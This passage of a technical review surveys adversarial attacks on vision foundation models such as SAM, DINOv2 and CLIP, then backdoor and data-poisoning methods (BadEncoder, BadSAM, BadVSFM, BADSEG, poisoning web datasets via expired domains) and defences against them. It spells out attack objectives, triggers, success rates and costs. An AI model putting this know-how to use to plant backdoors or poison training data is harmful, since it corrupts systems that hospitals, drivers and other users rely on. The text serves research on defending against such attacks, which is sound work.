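Small differences between the models build up because the gradient is a product of factors from each layer. If each of 12 layers had a single slope and fine-tuning raised every slope by 10%, the product would be about three times as large. That increase alone would not affect FGSM or PGD, which ignore the size of the gradient. In a real encoder, however, each factor is a large matrix, and changing it also changes the gradient's direction, so the attacker may raise a pixel value that should be lowered.

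### How UMI-GRAT compensates

Xia and colleagues' attack, UMI-GRAT, deals with this problem in two ways. The first is to add random noise to the calculation as a stand-in for the unknown effects of fine-tuning. If $f_i(x)$ stands for the features after layer $i$, the attacker maximises

$$\Big\|\,f_m(x+\delta)-f_m(x)+\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\varepsilon_i\big(f_i(x+\delta)-f_i(x)\big)\Big\|$$

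The first difference is the ordinary feature distance at the end of the encoder. The sum adds the differences at all the earlier layers, each multiplied by random noise $\varepsilon_i$. Without the noise, the attack can produce a change that works only because of exactly how the public encoder's layers fit together. The noise favours changes that still work after fine-tuning slightly alters how the layers behave.

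The second is a universal starting pattern, which gives the attack a head start on any image. Xia and colleagues prepared it using 20,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from SA-1B. For each image, they made two copies of the current pattern. They updated one with five ordinary attack steps, to see where a short attack would lead, and changed the other only as much as needed to fool the encoder on that image. They then averaged the two copies to get the new pattern. The final pattern should work fairly well on most images and be easy to adapt to a particular one.

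To attack a CT scan, the attacker adds the pattern, takes one step that makes the scan's average features more like those of ordinary photographs, and then takes ten steps with the noisy objective. Excluding the time to prepare the pattern, this took 0.36 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 0.32 seconds for a standard attack.

### Results on medical scans, shadows and camouflage

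Xia and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of system that other researchers had built from SAM. One outlines organs in abdominal CT scans, another finds shadows, and the third finds camouflaged objects. The perturbation budget was 10/255.

For the CT scans, the metric is the Dice score, which measures mask overlap, averaged over the organs. For shadows, it is the average of the error rate on shadow pixels and the error rate on all other pixels, so pure guessing would give about 50%. For camouflaged objects, the table shows a structure score, where 1 is best, on the COD10K dataset.

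| Attack | CT organs, Dice | Shadows, error rate | Camouflage, structure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88% | 1.43% | 0.883 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.83% | 4.31% | 0.372 |
| BSR | 25.7% | 5.20% | 0.414 |
| ILPD | 33.65% | 4.40% | 0.366 |
| UMI-GRAT | 5.22% | 12.46% | 0.360 |

MI-FGSM is a standard multi-step version of FGSM that carries over part of each step into the next. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while computing the attack, and ILPD works on features from the network's middle layers.

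On CT scans, UMI-GRAT did far more damage than any earlier attack, lowering the Dice score to 5.22%. At that score, an organ and a predicted mask that each cover 1,000 pixels share only about 52. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because Xia and colleagues repeated the attacks five times on part of the data and the scores hardly varied.

The shadow finder held up much better. Its error rate rose almost ninefold, but it still classified most pixels correctly. Combining UMI-GRAT with another method, PGN, raised the error rate to 33.98%, but some other combinations were less effective on shadows than UMI-GRAT alone. An attacker who cannot test images on the target would not know which combination to choose.

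On camouflaged objects, even MI-FGSM transferred well, and UMI-GRAT's advantage was tiny. On another camouflage dataset, CAMO, ILPD produced a lower structure score. The camouflage images are ordinary photographs like those SAM was trained on, and finding a hidden animal is close to SAM's original task. Xia and colleagues found that attacks on such images moved the features of the public and fine-tuned encoders by nearly the same distance. On CT scans and shadow pictures, MI-FGSM moved the fine-tuned encoder's features much less than the public encoder's.

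On CT scans, adding only the noise to MI-FGSM lowered the Dice score from 40.83% to 6.34%, whereas adding only the starting pattern lowered it to 37.54%. The pattern helped more than the noise on camouflaged objects, but there the attack had little room to improve. The noisy objective is therefore the more important idea, and it may partly explain why GRAT also came close to the best attack in one test on SAM 3.

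All three systems used light fine-tuning. The CT model used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of corrections to them. The other two used adapters, which are small new layers inserted between the frozen ones. Both methods keep the public weights, so the results support the third premise only for light fine-tuning.

The attacker also benefits from knowing which size of SAM the target came from. Xia and colleagues separately tested the public models in automatic mode. Images altered with UMI-GRAT on the smallest SAM reduced that model's mIoU to 2.21% and the largest model's to 15.41%. Images made on the medium model reduced the largest model's mIoU to 28.67%, slightly worse for the attacker than the 25.10% for MI-FGSM.

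### VeSCA and a wider range of systems

*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* extends these tests to more systems with an attack called VeSCA. VeSCA searches for a whole region of altered images that all fool the public model, on the assumption that part of the region will overlap with the images that fool the fine-tuned model. Most attacks search for a single altered image that works well on the public model but may stop working when the model changes slightly.

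The region consists of simplices, a family of shapes that includes triangles and tetrahedra. Each corner is an altered version of the image, and the points between are weighted averages of the corners. Averaging keeps the image within the perturbation budget. If a red value of 120 becomes 128 at one corner and 114 at another, any average of the two lies between 114 and 128. The researchers used four simplices with four corners each. They added the corners one at a time, choosing each so that random points in the shape had features far from those of the original image. From the third corner on, they also chose corners to make the shape large. The attacker then uses a random point from the region as the adversarial example.

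When VeSCA computes the first corner, it pulls the altered image's features towards the average for just 40 images from SA-1B. It doesn't need a starting pattern built from thousands of images. In a test on shadows, this step raised the error rate from 6.26% to 13.23%. The researchers suggest that an image very unlike SAM's training data can lead the attack in the wrong direction.

They tested two systems from Xia and colleagues' study and added SAM-Road, which maps roads in satellite images, and Grounded SAM, which segments objects that the user names. The budget was again 10/255. Recall is the share of real roads that SAM-Road finds, and AP is the measure Wang and colleagues used for SAM 3.

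| Attack | Shadows, error rate | SAM-Road, recall | Grounded SAM, AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01% | 67.9% | 51.3% |
| Attack-SAM | 1.43% | 47.1% | 46.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 3.01% | 34.1% | 42.1% |
| UMI-GRAT | 11.96% | 23.0% | 32.8% |
| VeSCA | 13.23% | 20.0% | 28.9% |

VeSCA was the strongest attack on every dataset, but its lead over UMI-GRAT was modest. The largest reported improvement, 12.7%, was on SAM-Road, where recall was 20.0% under VeSCA and 23.0% under UMI-GRAT. The gap of 2.9 points is 12.7% of the recall under UMI-GRAT. Both attacks removed about two thirds of the model's recall.

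Attack-SAM transferred worst, even though it uses the whole public model. A perturbation tailored to SAM's decoder is of little use against a system with a different decoder. An attacker targeting many systems therefore does better by ignoring the parts of SAM that developers usually replace.

Grounded SAM kept more than half its original score. It uses a separate detector to find the named objects before SAM outlines them, and an attack on SAM's encoder may leave that detector fairly intact.

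### One altered image, many tasks

UMI-GRAT and VeSCA can each defeat several systems, but each altered image was tested on only one task. An attacker might also want one image to fool several systems at once, because a photograph posted online might pass through a classifier, a search engine and a program that writes captions.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, tested this on 18 encoders, including several sizes of DINOv2. They used PGD to turn the image's features away from their original direction, without running any of the downstream parts. They first subtracted the average features of a set of ordinary images, because some encoders give all images fairly similar features and the subtraction makes it easier to measure what is specific to one image. The attack typically changed a colour value by about 2.5 on the scale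 of 0 to 255.

They compared this task-agnostic attack with task-specific attacks, which use the gradient of the complete system, including its output layers. Their measure of relative efficiency is

$$\eta=100\times\frac{P_{\text{agnostic}}-P_{\text{clean}}}{P_{\text{specific}}-P_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $P$ is the system's score under each condition. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 90% on clean images, 10% under a task-specific attack and 30% under the task-agnostic one. The specific attack removed 80 points and the agnostic one removed 60, so the relative efficiency is 60/80, or 75%. The attacker kept three quarters of the effect without knowing the task.

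The table shows results for the smallest DINOv2 model. Pulfer and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and trained one output layer for classification and another for segmentation.

| Attack | Classification, accuracy | Segmentation, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Aimed at classification | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Aimed at segmentation | 40.6% | 9.2% |
| Task-agnostic | 0.1% | 11.6% |

The task-agnostic attack did nearly as much damage to each task as the attack designed for that task, with a relative efficiency of 100% for classification and 97% for segmentation. It worked best when it targeted the features of individual image patches. A vision transformer like DINOv2 also produces one set of features for the whole image, and attacking that set alone reduced classification accuracy to 7.9% and the segmentation score to 19.2%.

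The damage extended to other tasks and encoders:

- **Image search.** With the smallest DINOv2, the score for finding other pictures of the same building fell from 82.1% to 0.6% on the easiest set of searches.
- **Classification by text.** CLIP's accuracy on photographs fell from 55.95% to 0.03%.
- **Captions and questions.** PaliGemma, which joins an image encoder to a language model, described three dogs near a fire hydrant as a cat eating a dead mouse. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell only from 95.9% to 76.0%, partly because a guess is often right.

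The attack on PaliGemma never ran the language model, which is much larger than the image encoder. Attacking the shared encoder therefore takes less compute than attacking the full model.

The effect of the task-agnostic attack varied between encoder families. With DINOv2, it sometimes harmed classification more than the task-specific attack did, which means the task-specific attack was not the strongest possible. With MAE and I-JEPA, which learn by predicting hidden parts of an image, it did much less harm than the task-specific attacks, so its relative efficiency is not near 100% for all encoders.

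Larger models resisted the attack slightly better. In the image search test, the largest DINOv2 scored 7.4% under attack, compared with 0.6% for the smallest. Pulfer and colleagues suggest that small models are easier to disrupt because they have fewer features. The difference matters little in practice, since image search fails at either score.

### Attacking what the model attends to

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) targets a different part of the encoder, the attention weights. In each layer of a vision transformer, these weights add up to 1 for each patch and determine how much information it takes from each of the others. An attack on them makes the model gather information from the wrong places.

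If $A_{r,c}$ is the weight that patch $r$ gives to patch $c$ in the last layer, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{r,c} A_{r,c}(x)\cdot A_{r,c}(x+\delta)$$

Suppose an image patch on a dog's ear gives a weight of 0.8 to the dog's head, 0.1 to the grass and 0.1 to the sky. If the attack changes nothing, the ear's contribution is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. If the attack swaps the weights of the head and the sky, the contribution falls to (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.17. Silva and colleagues combined this objective with one that moves the encoder's final features away from their original values.

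With a budget of 2/255, attacking only the final features made one vision transformer misclassify 97.9% of photographs, compared with 86.4% when attacking only the attention weights. Attacking attention worked better on tasks that depend on where things are. The table uses a budget of 8/255. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and a higher depth error means the model is less accurate.

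| Task | No attack | Final features | Attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with BLIP-2, CIDEr | 1.29 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Segmentation with DINOv2, mIoU | 42.0% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Depth with DINOv2, error | 0.49 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that attention matters more for detailed tasks and the final features matter more for broader ones. The pattern is plausible, but some differences are small. A segmenter is practically useless whether it scores 2.6% or 0.8%. The depth errors are also close for this model, although the gap was wider for a larger DINOv2 (1.07 against 1.35).

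Knowing the task still helped with depth estimation, where an attack designed for that task raised the error to 2.60, well above any of these. For segmentation, the attention attack was as strong as the specialised one.

### Light fine-tuning and full retraining

Most of these tests left the encoder frozen or nearly frozen. With a frozen encoder, the third premise is true almost by definition, because the attacker has an exact copy of the part under attack. The harder test is to attack an encoder after fine-tuning has changed all its weights.

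Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned each of three encoders to classify ImageNet photographs, once with LoRA and once by retraining all the weights. They then attacked the fine-tuned models with images computed on the public versions. The table gives the accuracy under the task-agnostic attack. MSN, like MAE, learns from partly hidden images.

| Encoder | Frozen | LoRA | All weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
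| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA gave almost no protection, which agrees with the CT scan result. Retraining all the weights stopped most of the attack. The retrained DINOv2 model still scored 92.4% under attack, so the attack lowered its accuracy by at most 7.6 points. Attacks aimed at classification transferred slightly better to the retrained MAE and MSN models, but their accuracy stayed above 75%.

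SAM-Road seems to contradict this. VeSCA reports tests on unmodified, adapter-tuned and fully fine-tuned encoders, and SAM-Road appears to be the fully fine-tuned one. Its recall still fell from 67.9% to 20.0%.

VeSCA's design for transfer explains only part of the difference, because the simple MI-FGSM attack also halved SAM-Road's recall. The image changes were probably larger, with a budget of 10/255 and no separate limit on the typical change. Another possible explanation is that full fine-tuning on ImageNet's large collection of photographs moves an encoder's weights far from their public values, while a short run on a small set of satellite images barely moves them. Neither study reports how far the weights moved, so this is a guess. A useful experiment would be to attack the same encoder at several points during full fine-tuning and measure its accuracy and its distance from the public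 weights.

The third premise is therefore well supported for frozen encoders and light fine-tuning, but uncertain for full retraining. The first two cases still cover many systems, because LoRA and similar methods are popular for using fewer resources than full retraining.

### Obstacles outside the laboratory

None of these four studies attacked a system in commercial use. The closest comparison is Shen and colleagues' test of Meta's public SAM demo, where their attack worked on some images but less reliably than in the laboratory.

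An attacker needs to control the image before the system receives it. This is easy when uploading their own photograph to a website, but much harder with a CT scan, which they would have to alter between the scanner and the segmentation software. Someone with such access to a hospital's files could do harm in simpler ways, so the medical result is better evidence of how attacks transfer than of the danger to patients.

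The system may also change the image before analysing it. Many websites resize pictures and compress them as JPEG files, which discards some fine detail. Pulfer and colleagues saved their altered images without such losses, and they acknowledge that their attack does not withstand resizing or flipping. They report no scores for altered images after these changes, so it is unknown how much the changes weaken the attack.

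On clean images, DINOv2's classification accuracy was 96.3% without changes, 95.9% after mirroring and 95.8% after fairly heavy JPEG compression. A company could therefore mirror or compress every upload with little loss of accuracy. Shrinking the images to 98 × 98 pixels did more harm, lowering the segmentation score from 81.4% to 61.3%. Such steps would mainly stop careless attackers, because an attacker who expected them could account for them when computing the attack, much as Croce and Hein did with cropping.

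A company may also keep its choice of encoder secret, and an attack built on the wrong encoder loses most of its effect. Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks rarely transferred between encoders, and with no clear pattern, even between different sizes of the same family. Silva and colleagues' combined attack, built on one version of CLIP, made ALBEF, another model that matches images with text, miss the correct caption only 2.4% of the time. It made a version of CLIP with a convolutional encoder miss 6.4% of the time.

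Secrecy may protect less well against a stronger attack. In another test, Pulfer and colleagues allowed changes about two and a half times as large and computed them on an encoder called iBOT. With ordinary PGD, DINOv2 still classified 85.5% of the images correctly. With SIA, which applies varied transformations to parts of the image while computing the attack, DINOv2's accuracy fell to 39.2%, and MSN's fell from 75.1% to 17.9%.

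## Can hidden triggers be planted in a large vision model through its training?

An attacker can plant hidden triggers, or backdoors, in a large vision model, most reliably by tampering with a public model and offering the altered copy for download. One tampered version of SAM 2 returned an empty mask more than 90% of the time when every frame had a small patch in the corner and the user clicked on an object or drew a box around it. An attacker can also post poisoned images on the web for developers to collect as training data. This works on models that learn from captions, such as CLIP, but does not carry over directly to SAM or DINOv2, which learned without captions. Fine-tuning on clean images weakens backdoors in conventional segmenters, but it did not remove the one in the tampered SAM 2.

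### Backdoors in conventional models

Research on backdoors began in 2017 with BadNet, an attack on image classifiers. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and changes their labels to a class he has chosen. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs of road signs carry a yellow square and the label "speed limit", whatever sign they show. Whoever trains a classifier on this collection minimises

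$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}L\big(f(x),y\big)+\sum_{x\in D_{\text{trig}}}L\big(f(x\oplus b),t\big)$$

where $x\oplus b$ is an image with the trigger $b$ added and $t$ is the attacker's chosen label. The 100 altered photographs have little in common except the yellow square, so the easiest way to lower the second sum is to associate the square with "speed limit". The first sum keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary photographs, so an ordinary accuracy test reveals nothing.

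A backdoor attacker, unlike one who uses adversarial examples, does the work before or during training. Afterwards, the attacker needs neither the model's weights nor its gradients, and the trigger can be a printed sticker.

In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to models that label every pixel. Their trigger was a Hello Kitty picture covering about 0.6% of a street photograph. In the poisoned images, they relabeled every car pixel as "road" and left the other labels unchanged. They never put the trigger on a car, because a real attacker can stick a picture on a wall but cannot choose which cars drive past it. The attack can still work because these models use a pixel's surroundings to decide its label.

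The attack's success rate was the share of car pixels that the model labelled "road" when the trigger was present. The table gives the results for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes.

| Poisoned share of training images | Trigger placed at random | Trigger placed near the car | Random relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.7% | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| 5% | 62.1% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 96.8% |

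For the last column, Lan and colleagues also gave 50,000 other pixels in each poisoned image a random label from among the classes in that image. Nearby pixels don't explain these labels, so the model has to use more of the image to predict them, which makes it more sensitive to a distant trigger. When they moved the trigger 120 to 150 pixels away from the car, the 5% attack with random relabelling still succeeded on 90.8% of car pixels, while the version that had always placed the trigger near the car fell to 45.6%.

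Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, with an mIoU of about 73% for both poisoned and clean models. When the trigger was printed on a large sheet and filmed outdoors, the attack's success rate fell to between 60% and 64%, depending on the method, so the backdoor works in the physical world but less reliably.

Cityscapes has 2,975 training images, so a 5% share is about 149 photographs. The attacker has to supply the false masks as well as the pictures, which is realistic only if the developer gets labelled data from outsiders. Large vision models give an attacker more openings:

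- He can put images on the web before a developer collects them for pretraining.
- He can tamper with a finished encoder and offer it for download.
- He can poison the data that a customer uses for fine-tuning, or publish a fine-tuned model with a backdoor already in it.

### A few hundred images among millions

Carlini and Terzis (2021) report in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that earlier attacks on conventional models that left the labels looking correct needed to poison about 1% of the training data on average. That would be 4 million of CLIP's 400 million image-caption pairs, but they found that attacks on models like CLIP need far fewer.

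To plant a trigger in CLIP, researchers added a 16 × 16 pixel patch, covering about half a percent of the image, to a variety of photographs. To make CLIP associate the patch with "basketball", for example, they searched the dataset for captions containing that word and attached them to the altered photographs. The captions need to vary because CLIP's image and text encoders learn together. If every poisoned photograph had the same caption, training could match the pairs by changing only that caption's features, leaving the image encoder unchanged. With many different captions, the simplest adjustment is to change the features of the patch.

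Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP-style models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned images from the web. With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the set, the trigger patch worked about half the time when the model classified images by comparing them with text. The features of two unrelated photographs normally had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but this rose to 0.78 when both carried the patch, so the patch largely determined the features.

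Making the model misclassify one particular photograph, without a trigger, was even easier. Three poisoned copies among the 3 million images succeeded 40% of the time. This attack, called targeted poisoning, is less useful to an attacker than a backdoor because it works only on an image chosen in advance.

The most worrying result is that the attacker needed a roughly fixed number of poisoned images rather than a fixed share of the dataset. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 images or 3 million. However, 75 poisoned images were enough for datasets of up to about a million but became less effective at 2 and 3 million, so it would be unsafe to assume that 300 would be enough among 400 million.

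Larger models were also easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million did every time. A small model may lack the capacity to learn a rare pattern alongside everything else. These results support the idea that scale makes a threat worse, but Carlini and Terzis lacked the resources to test anything larger, and the biggest DINOv2 has more than 30 times as many parameters as their biggest model.

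### How an attacker gets images into the collection

Attackers can poison such small shares of a training set when developers collect the data without curating it. Developers who gather hundreds of millions of images cannot have people check them, so a wrong caption does not need to look plausible. The automatic filters are meant to remove clutter, such as exact duplicates, and an attacker can get around them by adding a little noise to each copy.

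Attackers still have to get their images into the model's training dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed a cheap way to do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some website owners later let their domains expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and serve a different image from the old address, so everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new image with the old caption.

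They calculated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset they examined for $60 a year, and at least 0.05% for $1,000. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images, far more than the 300 that Carlini and Terzis used. New datasets are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

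The attacker cannot edit the captions, since they are in the published list, but he can look for captions that already mention the class he wants and buy the domains that host their images. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M, using domains that would have cost $1,000. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a CLIP-style model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen photograph as the attacker wanted in 60% of the tests. In a separate test, 1,000 images were enough to make a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen photograph as indecent more than 90% of the time.

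Both tests used targeted poisoning, not a trigger. Together, the two studies make a web-scale backdoor look feasible, although neither planted a trigger through purchased domains. One demonstrated the backdoor on 3 million images, and the other showed that an attacker can afford enough images in a collection more than 100 times larger.

Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains from ten datasets to find out whether anyone still downloads these lists. They logged the requests without serving any images, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also compared images and domain ownership in two datasets up to August 2022 and found no evidence of an attack.

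The obvious defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, so that downloaders can reject any image that differs from the original. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. But these checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In LAION-400M, at least 175 million images had changed noticeably within months of the release, so a strict check would have rejected more than 40% of the dataset.

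These attacks depend on captions to connect the trigger with a target. DINOv2 learned from images alone, and SAM learned from masks that Meta's annotators and software produced. Someone who swaps a picture on a website cannot change those masks. They might still influence what either model learns, but would need a different method.

### Tampering with a finished encoder

An attacker can avoid the cost and uncertainty of poisoning web data by tampering with a finished encoder instead. *BadEncoder* (2021) presents such an attack. Classifiers that customers build on the tampered encoder inherit its backdoor, even when they perform different tasks.

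The backdoor passes from encoder to classifier through the features. The attacker continues to train the encoder so that any image with the trigger gets features like those of a chosen picture, such as a stop sign, while other images keep roughly their original features. A customer then adds an output layer and trains it on photographs without the trigger, some of which show stop signs. The output layer learns to label those features "stop sign", so it gives the same label to any image with the trigger.

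The attacker does not need the customer's data but must guess something about the customer's task. If the customer's labels are all types of skin lesion, a trigger that imitates a stop sign will produce an arbitrary label.

The *BadEncoder* attack worked on two encoders in real use, Google's encoder pretrained on ImageNet and OpenAI's CLIP. *BadEncoder* reports high success rates with little loss of accuracy in the downstream classifiers, and finds existing defences insufficient. This directly supports the argument that a shared encoder is a single point of failure.

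A downstream model is less certain to inherit a backdoor that comes from poisoned web data. Carlini and Terzis found that a trigger could work when their model compared images with text but fail when they trained a new output layer on the same encoder. They did not explain the difference. A possible reason is that poisoned captions tie the trigger to certain words, whereas an attacker who edits the encoder can match the trigger's features directly to those of real pictures.

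More recent work on CLIP also indicates that tampering with a finished model takes much less training than planting a backdoor during pretraining. To test a way of removing backdoors, *CleanCLIP* (2023) planted them by pretraining a model from scratch, with 64 passes through about 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) planted them in finished CLIP models by fine-tuning, with 10 passes through 500,000 pairs. That set also had 1,500 poisoned pairs, whose captions contained the word "banana". Counting repeated passes, tampering used roughly one fortieth as many training examples.

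### A backdoored version of SAM for a special task

SAM does poorly on some specialised images, and many people have published versions fine-tuned for a particular use. In *BadSAM*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who publishes such a version with a backdoor in it. The model is attractive to users because it performs better than SAM on the advertised task.

The researchers added adapters to the smallest version of SAM and trained only the adapters and the decoder on the camouflage dataset CAMO. In 10% of the training images, they put a Hello Kitty icon in the lower right corner and replaced the correct mask with one that covered only the icon. The trained model should therefore ignore the camouflaged animal whenever the icon is present.

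On clean images, the backdoored model's structure score was 0.83, compared with 0.85 for a clean model trained the same way. On images with the trigger, the backdoored model's masks matched the attacker's with a score of 0.92.

This is preliminary evidence for a strong attack. A high score is not surprising, because the target was always a bright icon in the same corner, which is much easier to outline than a camouflaged animal. Guan and colleagues also did not report how the clean model responds to the icon. It might also mark the icon as the most conspicuous object in the picture, in which case the backdoor would not account for all of the effect.

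### Why BadNet fails on SAM 2

Backdoor methods that work on classifiers do not necessarily work on a model that takes prompts. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, tested four existing kinds of trigger on SAM 2. They added a trigger to 5% of the training frames and paired those frames with an empty mask, so that the model would learn to segment nothing whenever the trigger appeared. They measured success as the share of frames in which the model's mask was completely empty.

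With click prompts on the DAVIS videos, the four attacks succeeded in 3.4% to 4.0% of frames. A model trained on clean data returned an empty mask in 2.1% of frames, so the backdoors had almost no effect. With boxes or full masks as prompts, the attacks never succeeded.

To find the cause, the researchers examined the gradients, which determine how each training example changes the weights. For BadNet, they compared the image encoder's gradients for a clean frame and its triggered copy. These tended to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.27. Training therefore adjusted the encoder in much the same way for both, and the encoder did not develop separate features for the trigger. Its attention maps also looked nearly identical with and without the patch.

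The prompt makes the attack harder. A click or box gives the decoder the object's location, and in 95% of the training frames the correct output is the object at that location. A classifier receives no such hint, so a trigger has to override only what the image shows.

### BadVSFM's two training stages

Zhang, Sun and colleagues then designed an attack called BadVSFM that trains the encoder and decoder separately. They begin with a reference model trained on clean videos. In stage 1, they change only the image encoder $f$ and minimise

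$$\frac{1}{|D_{\text{trig}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{trig}}}\big\|f(x)-f'(x^*)\big\|_2^2+\frac{1}{|D_{\text{clean}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{clean}}}\big\|f(x)-f'(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $f'$ is the reference encoder and $x^*$ is a picture the attacker has chosen. The first term gives every frame with the trigger the features of that one picture, whatever the frame really shows. The second keeps the features of clean frames where they were. The encoder can satisfy both only by detecting the trigger, which ordinary training had not made it do.

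Stage 2 freezes the encoder and trains the mask decoder. On frames with the trigger, the decoder learns to return an empty mask whether the prompt is a click, a box or a full mask. On clean frames, an extra loss term keeps its scores close to those of the reference decoder.

The table gives the success rates on DAVIS with 5% of the training frames poisoned.

| Trigger | Click | Box | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
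| Solid patch in the corner (BadNet) | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% |
| Faint texture in the corner (Blended) | 95.3% | 94.1% | 66.1% |
| Slight warping of the picture (WaNet) | 85.5% | 87.0% | 43.6% |
| Change to the picture's coarse structure (FIBA) | 64.9% | 52.2% | 26.3% |

Results on LVOS, a dataset of longer videos, were within a few points of these. A full mask in the first frame is the hardest prompt to override because it gives SAM 2 the object's exact outline. The patch did better against full masks when more frames were poisoned, reaching 74.3% when 15% were poisoned. The share of poisoned frames matters less here than in Lan and colleagues' attack, because this attacker runs the training and can poison as many frames as he likes.

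With click prompts, stage 1 alone made 94.4% of masks disappear, while stage 2 alone did so for 3.9%. The backdoor is therefore mostly in the encoder, and the main benefit of stage 2 is to repair the damage that stage 1 does to performance on clean videos. The mIoU on clean videos with click prompts was 0.389 after stage 1 alone and 0.556 after both stages.

That repair is incomplete. The model with the patch backdoor had an mIoU of 0.556 with clicks and 0.852 with boxes, compared with 0.642 and 0.902 for the model trained only on clean data. Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe clean performance as largely preserved, but they mostly compare it with the failed backdoors, which had also lost accuracy. A user who compared the backdoored model with a good clean one might notice the difference but would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

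Ordinary objects also worked as triggers. When the researchers inserted a leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball into the videos, clicks returned an empty mask in 91% to 94% of frames. They added these objects digitally, so this is weaker evidence about real scenes than Lan and colleagues' outdoor test. The trigger was also in every frame of the test videos. If the trigger appeared in only some frames, SAM 2's memory of the clean frames might help it find the clicked object again.

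They repeated the attack on four models based on SAM 2, including MedSAM2, which is for medical images, and EdgeTAM, which is small enough to run on a phone. EdgeTAM was about as vulnerable as SAM 2, with an attack success rate of 93.2% for clicks and 92.1% for boxes. They planted a new backdoor in each model and did not test whether a backdoor in SAM 2 would carry over to models built from it.

### BADSEG's attacks through data alone

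In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can only contribute training data and so cannot use BadVSFM's special losses. Their attack, BADSEG, first trains a substitute model on similar data, then uses it to search for a good trigger shape, size, position, number of copies and opacity. These are choices from a list, such as circle or triangle, so there is no gradient between them. BADSEG therefore starts with a weighted blend of all the options and gradually shifts the weight to the best one.

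For conventional segmenters, BADSEG also uses the substitute to find pairs of classes with similar features, such as "car" and "road", because a model confuses these more easily. On BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, it caused 94% of car pixels to be labeled as road. The reverse attack, which labels empty road as cars, had a success rate of 98%. The main tests poisoned 20% of the training images, but poisoning 5% still gave success rates of 88% and 93%, respectively.

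SAM has no classes to confuse, so Zhang, Tian and colleagues dropped the class-pairing step and changed the masks in the poisoned data instead. They tried three attacks:

- Mask distortion changes the shape, position or extent of the mask, and succeeded 91.3% of the time.
- Mask erasure removes the mask and succeeded 90.8% of the time.
- Mask injection creates a mask where there is no object, and succeeded 91.7% of the time.

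The attacked model was a small version of SAM 2, although the paper calls it SAM. The test data were LabPics, a set of 2,187 pictures of chemical experiments and everyday vessels.

These results seem to contradict the failure of BadNet on SAM 2, since BADSEG also poisons training data and still erased most masks. BADSEG's optimised trigger may explain part of the difference, and the scoring probably explains another part. BadVSFM's tests counted a frame as a success only if no pixel of the mask remained, whereas BADSEG's measure for conventional segmenters is the share of affected pixels. A mask that lost 90% of its area would score 0 on the first measure and 90% on the second. The amount of training and the share of poisoned data may also differ. For its SAM test, BADSEG does not report the poisoning rate, clean accuracy, or separate results for clicks and boxes. Its results cast doubt on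 the claim that prompt-driven models resist ordinary data poisoning, but the evidence is thin.

### Detecting and removing a backdoor

Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested BADSEG against six defences on a conventional segmenter, but not on SAM. The table shows results for the attack that makes the model label cars as road. Without a defence, this attack succeeded on 94.3% of pixels. The last three defences are measured by the probability that the detector gives a random poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

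| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on clean images | Attack success 52.9% |
| Pruning | Switches off the channels that clean images use least | Attack success 93.4% |
| ABL | Separates images with unusual training losses and retrains without them | Attack success 77.5% |
| STRIP | Disturbs the image and checks whether the output stays suspiciously constant | Detection 0.50 |
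| TeCo | Compares how well the output withstands different kinds of corruption | Detection 0.61 |
| Beatrix | Looks for unusual correlations among the model's internal features | Detection 0.51 |

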